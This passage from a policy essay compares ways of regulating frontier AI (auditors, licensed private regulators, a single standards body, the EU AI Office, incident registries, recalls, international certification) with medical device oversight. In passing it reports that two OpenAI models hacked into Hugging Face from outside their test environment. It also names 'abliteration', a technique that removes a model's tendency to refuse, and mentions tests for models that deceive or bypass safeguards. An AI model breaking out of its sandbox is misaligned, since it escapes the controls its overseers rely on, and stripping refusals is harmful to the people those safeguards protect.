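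The developer must give auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. For security reasons, it can make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law, the methods used and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it generally has to explain what kind of material it removed and why. The state also receives only the redacted copy, so officials may struggle to judge whether the auditor was thorough.

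The Act does not stop a developer from changing auditors after a bad report, but the developer would still have to publish that report, which makes the change less useful. However, the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report, and the Act has no rule on audits that end earlier. A developer that expected bad findings could cancel the contract, hire another firm and publish only the second firm's report. In contrast, companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

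The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to the developer. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and does not let members of the public sue for violations. Other laws might allow such a claim, but the PIP litigation shows how slow and uncertain suing can be.

### Licensed regulators competing for clients

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, would give private assessors a much larger role. They propose that governments set the results regulation must achieve and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could switch to another. Clark and Hadfield both had ties to OpenAI, which such regulators might have overseen.

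For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might analyse data from the cars to detect dangerous behaviour, while another might require changes to the software. Clark and Hadfield intend regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not by being lenient, because any regulator whose clients missed the government's target could lose its licence.

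Clark and Hadfield recognise that a private regulator might help its clients cheat to win business. Their safeguards include independence from AI companies, government audits and limits on each regulator's market share. In their example of delivery drones, the government could try to hack the drones' software to test whether a regulator's methods work. When a client switches regulators, the old regulator might also have to give the client's test results to the new one. Clark and Hadfield suggest this to make switching easier, but it would also let the new regulator see earlier failures.

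The approach depends on the government being able to measure results. Car accidents are frequent enough to count, but disasters caused by frontier AI should be rare. Suppose that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% among a strict regulator's clients and 2% among a lax regulator's. The chances that each regulator has a clean record after ten years are

0.99¹⁰ = 90% and 0.98¹⁰ = 82%

The government would probably see no disaster under either regulator, so it could not tell from outcomes which one was lax. It would have to rely on tests and inspections, which require much of the expertise it hoped to buy from the private sector.

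Clark and Hadfield also examine credit rating agencies, a case where private oversight failed. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers they rated. Many of the securities behind the 2008 financial crisis had top ratings until shortly before they collapsed. Research that Clark and Hadfield cite found that S&P issued more optimistic ratings than its competitors after errors damaged its reputation. A loss of reputation can therefore make an assessor more lenient if it needs to win back the companies it assesses.

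The second failure was at Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator. One government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers, but reviewed the work of only nine in 2014. Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulators need independence and well-funded public supervision.

Clark and Hadfield take a more hopeful example from medical devices: the shared audits of the MDSAP programme, rather than Europe's notified bodies. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711 in under two years, which shows that companies found the audits convenient. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that it was too early to judge whether the audits worked.

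### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single private body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under a federal agency's supervision.

The body would use regularly updated tests to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for up to 30 days before release. The assessment would test for dangerous hacking and biological capabilities, and for attempts to bypass safeguards or deceive people. Once it had proved reliable, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.

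Under Hassabis's proposal, developers could not shop for a lenient assessor, because there would be only one. The greater risk is that the industry would influence it. AI companies would provide most of its funding and help design the first tests, and Hassabis runs one of the companies it would assess. To limit this influence, he proposes federal oversight, a board that includes independent experts, and secret tests that developers could not prepare for. Outside auditors would help with the work, but the proposal does not specify who would choose them. If developers did, they could still look for lenient auditors.

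The proposal also leaves room for competition between countries. A developer whose model failed could still launch it abroad first, unless export controls prevented this, much as manufacturers sold implants in Europe that the FDA had not approved. If the developer published the weights, Americans could download the rejected model anyway. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval when the only incentive is access to the US market. That incentive is weak for a company with few American customers.

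Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, notes that within days of Hassabis's essay the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Hassabis wanted the body operating by the end of the year, but in late September the government was still relying on voluntary commitments.

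### The four designs compared

| | AI Act notified bodies | Illinois auditors | Regulatory markets | Hassabis's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Usually the provider | The developer | The AI company, from a licensed list | Nobody, as there is only one |
| Who pays? | The provider | The developer | The AI company | Mostly the industry |
| Are refusals shared? | Yes, but not early withdrawals | Finished reports are public, with redactions | Perhaps, if test results follow the client | Not specified |
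| Who checks the assessor? | National authorities and the Commission | No licensing authority | The governments that license it | The federal government |
| How far is approval valid? | Throughout the EU | Illinois, and it is not a permit to release | Wherever the regulator has a licence or a government accepts another's | The United States |

The AI Act's system for biometrics most resembles the old device system, because a provider can gain access to the whole EU market through one body that it chooses and pays. Illinois has the weakest control over who may be an assessor, but its audits do not oblige any other state to accept a model. A regulatory market could become more like the device system if governments accepted one another's licences. Clark and Hadfield suggest that San Francisco might accept a drone regulator licensed by Los Angeles. If it did, a lenient licence in Los Angeles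 would affect people in San Francisco.

### Expertise and speed

The main argument for competing assessors is that governments lack the money and skills to keep up with AI. Clark and Hadfield point out that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. Safety researchers could leave AI companies to start private regulators, which could pay them well. Because these regulators would compete for clients, they would have more reason than a public monopoly to develop better tests and work quickly.

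Europe's notified bodies offered quick reviews, partly by asking for less evidence, and manufacturers gained little from choosing a stricter review. Competition is likely to improve whatever the paying client values, which includes safety only if customers, courts or governments penalise companies for using a lax assessor. The Gujarat experiment showed that governments can use private auditors without letting the audited companies choose or pay them.

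The pressure could be greater in frontier AI than in devices because auditors would have so few clients. The certification firm that the BMJ's reporters met in Seoul had more than 1,000. If each paid the same, losing one would cost the firm less than 0.1% of its income. A specialist AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would lose 20%. A large accounting firm could more easily afford to lose an audit, but it might hope to sell the developer other services. Illinois bans a "financial interest" between the auditor and the developer but doesn't specify whether contracts for other services count.

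Outsiders may catch a lax AI auditor sooner than they could a lax device certifier. Once a model is public, independent researchers can test its safeguards within days, while the battery failures in the Nanostim pacemaker took years to appear. But researchers cannot easily check how well a developer protects its model from theft or how it uses unreleased models internally, so the public depends much more on the auditor for these risks.

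None of these arrangements has yet produced data on outcomes. The AI Act's duties for biometric systems start in December 2027 and the Illinois audits in 2028, while the other two designs are still proposals. The first Illinois reports will show what auditors found, but if nearly all are favourable, readers will not be able to tell whether the developers complied or the auditors were too lenient.

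## Which medical safeguards would work for frontier AI

Medicine has used other safeguards besides private review. The EU sends many new drugs to a single agency, joint-replacement registries count failed hip implants, and recalls stop hospitals from implanting more of a bad device. Most of these have a rough counterpart in frontier AI, though several would protect people less well from a dangerous model than from a dangerous implant.

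### One regulator for the whole EU

A developer of a general-purpose model cannot choose a more lenient regulator within the EU, because a single regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises these models for all 27 member states. The Office's powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can demand documents, require access to a model and evaluate it, order the developer to fix problems or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines.

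EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, 3% would be €600 million. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

Central authorisation of medicines has the best record of preventing companies from choosing their reviewer, and the AI Office shares that strength. But AI developers, unlike drug companies, do not need approval before they release a product. The Commission may evaluate a model before release, but the developer can also release it first and answer the AI Office's questions afterwards.

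The AI Office also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By contrast, national drug agencies do most of the scientific assessment behind a central medicines approval. Outsiders can help the office a little, since anyone can complain to it about a suspected violation, and it has separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

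A single authority removes competition among member states but not between the EU and other countries. Unlike the small state in the earlier example, an EU regulator has to count the harm to all Europeans. But the EU has only about 5.5% of the world's population, so if a model's harm spreads evenly around the world, even the AI Office is accountable to only a small share of the people harmed.

### Approval before release

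*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models. It makes ten recommendations and treats seven of them as groundwork to pursue first. So even a supporter of approval does not think regulators could simply copy the FDA's procedure.

Regulators already apply medical safeguards to AI, and by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use it. A program that looks for tumours in scans has one purpose, so its maker can run it on scans with known diagnoses and count the mistakes. Frontier models are harder to test because the same model may teach French, draft contracts and search software for security holes, and good results on one task reveal little about the dangers of another.

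To get premarket approval, a manufacturer must show that its device is safe and effective for its intended use. For a frontier model, a regulator would instead need a list of dangers, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and a pass mark for each. The list would omit any danger that nobody had thought of. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that the abilities of frontier models may be hard to predict, and that systems built on top of a model can transform what it can do. A regulator that approved the original model would not have tested those systems.

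Approval before release may also come too late, because a model, unlike a hip implant in a warehouse, can do damage before its developer sells it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Thieves can also copy a finished model before its release. For these reasons Trager and colleagues suggest that regulation may have to cover a model's development as well as its release.

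A regulator can have a model attempt thousands of tasks in a day, so testing it usually takes much less time than testing an implant. Regulators could therefore require a lot of evidence before approving a model without causing the three-year gap that opened between Europe and America for high-risk devices. Some tests would still be slow, especially those that measure how much a model helps people working in a laboratory.

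### Shared tests

Government testers from several countries already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By mid-2025 its members had run three rounds of joint tests. They used the third to compare methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, rather than to decide whether particular models were fit for release.

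The closest medical counterpart to the AI network is MDSAP, the programme of shared inspections for device manufacturers. The AI network is looser, since no regulator appears to have agreed to accept the network's results in place of its own tests.

AI models are easier to test jointly than implants. European researchers would need hundreds of patients to repeat an American trial of a heart valve, but two institutes with access to the same model can run identical tests and find out within days whether their results agree.

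Getting that access is harder. Trager and colleagues explain that some tests require only sending requests to a model and reading its answers, while others require knowledge of its internal workings or training. Testers who see more can judge a model better, but they can also leak more of the developer's secrets. A government may be reluctant to let officials from a rival country examine its leading company's newest model that closely.

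Shared tests reduce the incentive to seek a lenient country only if governments require them. In the company's calculation at the start, C was the cost of the evidence the lenient market does not require. If one country requires a common test and another does not, C is as large as before.

### Reports of harm

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. Most large developers have customers in both states, so they will probably follow the 72-hour deadline for incidents that both laws cover. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

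A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that officials hear about them promptly. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog, according to 高. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone.

These duties all fall on the developer, which can blame a user or decide an incident was not serious enough to report, much as DePuy blamed surgeons when its ASR hips failed. The joint registry that exposed the failures did not depend on the manufacturer's judgement, but AI appears to have no equivalent.

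Such a registry would compare misuse with total use. Suppose two developers each report 12 cases in which criminals used their model for a serious cyberattack. The first model handled 40 million programming sessions and the second 10 million. The rates are 0.3 and 1.2 cases per million sessions, so misuse of the second model was four times as common.

Developers of hosted models could easily supply the number of sessions, because the models run on computers that they or their cloud providers control. The number of attacks is much harder to establish. A surgeon can identify a failed hip implant from its label, but the victim of a cyberattack seldom knows whether the attacker used a model, or which one. A developer that monitors its users closely will also find more misuse than one that doesn't, so the more careful company could report worse figures. Nobody counts the uses of open-weight models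 or the attacks made with them.

### What a recall can reach

A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than any manufacturer can withdraw an implant, because nobody has to trace the users or operate on them. In June, for example, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer. But switching off a model does not undo what people have already done with it, so an attacker who used it to write a malicious program still has the program.

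Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. DePuy's recall could not remove the ASR from patients who already had it, but surgeons stopped implanting more. If a developer deletes its weights from a public website, people who have already downloaded them can keep making copies, and the number of users can keep rising.

Signers of the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security accepted this limit. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control". For open-weight models, the signers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They say addressing this risk is important but do not promise any particular measure.

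Because published weights cannot be recalled, it would make sense to require more evidence before a developer releases them than before it opens a hosted service. A developer could also offer the hosted version first and publish the weights some months later, after outsiders have had time to look for faults. The delay would postpone some of the benefits of open models, including for researchers who need the weights to study safety. It would also do nothing about developers in countries that do not ask for it.

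### What a country gains by waiting

A faulty implant harms the people who receive it, often over several years. A country that can tolerate a delay can therefore protect its own people effectively by letting other countries use the implant first. This protected Americans from the resurfacing version of the ASR.

Waiting protects a country much less from a frontier model than from a medical implant. Suppose that a model would cause 1,000 units of harm in a year if every country admitted it, with 300 falling on its users, through harms such as bad advice, and 700 on other people, through cyberattacks and fraud. If both kinds of harm were spread evenly across the world's population, a country with 5% of that population would bear 15 units of harm to users and 35 to other people. Keeping the model out would prevent the 15 but not the 35, because criminals abroad could still use the model against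 the country's citizens. Waiting would therefore remove 30% of the harm to the country, whereas with an implant it would remove all of it. Waiting may even increase the 35, because the country's hospitals and banks would have to look for weaknesses in their software without the model, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did while it waited for Mythos 5.

Waiting is still useful for some purposes. A country that delays a hosted model for a month may learn how easily people get around the model's safeguards, and can ask for fixes before its own citizens use it. It will learn little about rare disasters, since even a fairly dangerous model would probably go a year without one. And if the first disaster is bad enough, it will also harm the countries that waited.

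Developers can make caution more effective by staging a release by user rather than by country. They might first give the model to a few hundred vetted organisations in several countries, then widen access if nothing goes wrong. This is closer to a clinical trial than to selling an implant in one country before another. It limits the harm to outsiders, as long as the first users are trustworthy and nobody steals the model from them.

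### Certifying governments instead of companies

If a country cannot protect itself by refusing a model, it has a reason to care how other countries regulate. Trager and colleagues propose that governments set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions. Its inspectors would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them, rather than approve individual companies or models.

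Countries in the scheme would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those jurisdictions. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a member would have to enforce them to keep its own certificate.

Two of the co-authors worked at Microsoft, which such a scheme would regulate, though the report does not necessarily represent their employers' views. Its main models come from transport:

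- In aviation, a UN agency called the International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.
- In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way. Ships from a country that fails can face costly inspections, or other countries may detain them or turn them away from their ports.

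In both systems a country can refuse to accept another country's weak oversight, which Europe's rules for medical devices did not allow.

The formula for the host government shows what a trade sanction would add. A government relaxed its review when its gain, b, exceeded its own share of the harm, s × h. Let t be the cost of losing trade and q the chance that inspectors notice the lax review. The government now relaxes only when

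b > s × h + q × t

The small state in the earlier example had a net gain of 0.52 units. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing what it did, a sanction of more than 1.04 units is enough to change its decision. The sanction does not have to match the 39 units that all the states together lost.

A large host is much harder to deter. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's population gains 100 units from lax rules that cause 1,000 units of harm worldwide. It bears 40 units of that harm, which leaves a net gain of 60. With the same 50% chance of being sanctioned, the loss from the sanction would have to exceed 120 units to deter it. Other countries would also hurt themselves by refusing anything that its leading models had helped to make. The scheme would therefore work best against small states that try to attract developers, and worst against the United States and China.

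Inspectors would also struggle to identify the goods. A port official can see a ship's flag but can't tell by looking at a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. Restrictions on chips look more practical, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Existing export-control groups, which limit trade in items such as missile parts, also have a "no undercut" policy, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another. This policy directly addresses the kind of shopping around that device manufacturers did among notified bodies.

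National regulators would still inspect companies in their own country, which helps keep technical secrets within the country but means that a government would be judging its own most valuable firms. The international audits are supposed to correct for this, as the joint assessments of notified bodies did, but the auditors would have to detect leniency without seeing everything the national regulator saw. Small countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

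*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start it and use trade to draw in the rest. According to the full report, the stricter version could unravel if a key market left. No group of governments has yet adopted the plan.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

The agreements governments reached in late 2026 are much weaker. The Paris Call, which President Macron hosted on 9 November, has three main commitments. Signers are to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Developers are to disclose their models' abilities and known risks and support independent testing "where appropriate". Governments and companies are to share warnings about serious incidents, and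 governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Comparable results would help a regulator that lacks the resources to test every model itself. But the most useful findings about biological weapons or hacking are also the most sensitive, so they may never reach the public collection. The signers did not agree on a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. They also did not promise to keep out a model that another signer had found dangerous, so a developer could still launch first wherever the rules were weakest.

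The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six initial signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's list the next day added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Companies that signed included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

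In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia signed a separate set of ten principles for responsible development in early December, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

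On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

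UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held manufacturers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In aviation, governments can do this partly by refusing another country's planes. Common tests and incident reports would give governments better information about each other's models, but a country that gains from hosting AI developers under lax rules would still need a reason to tighten them. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to provide that reason.
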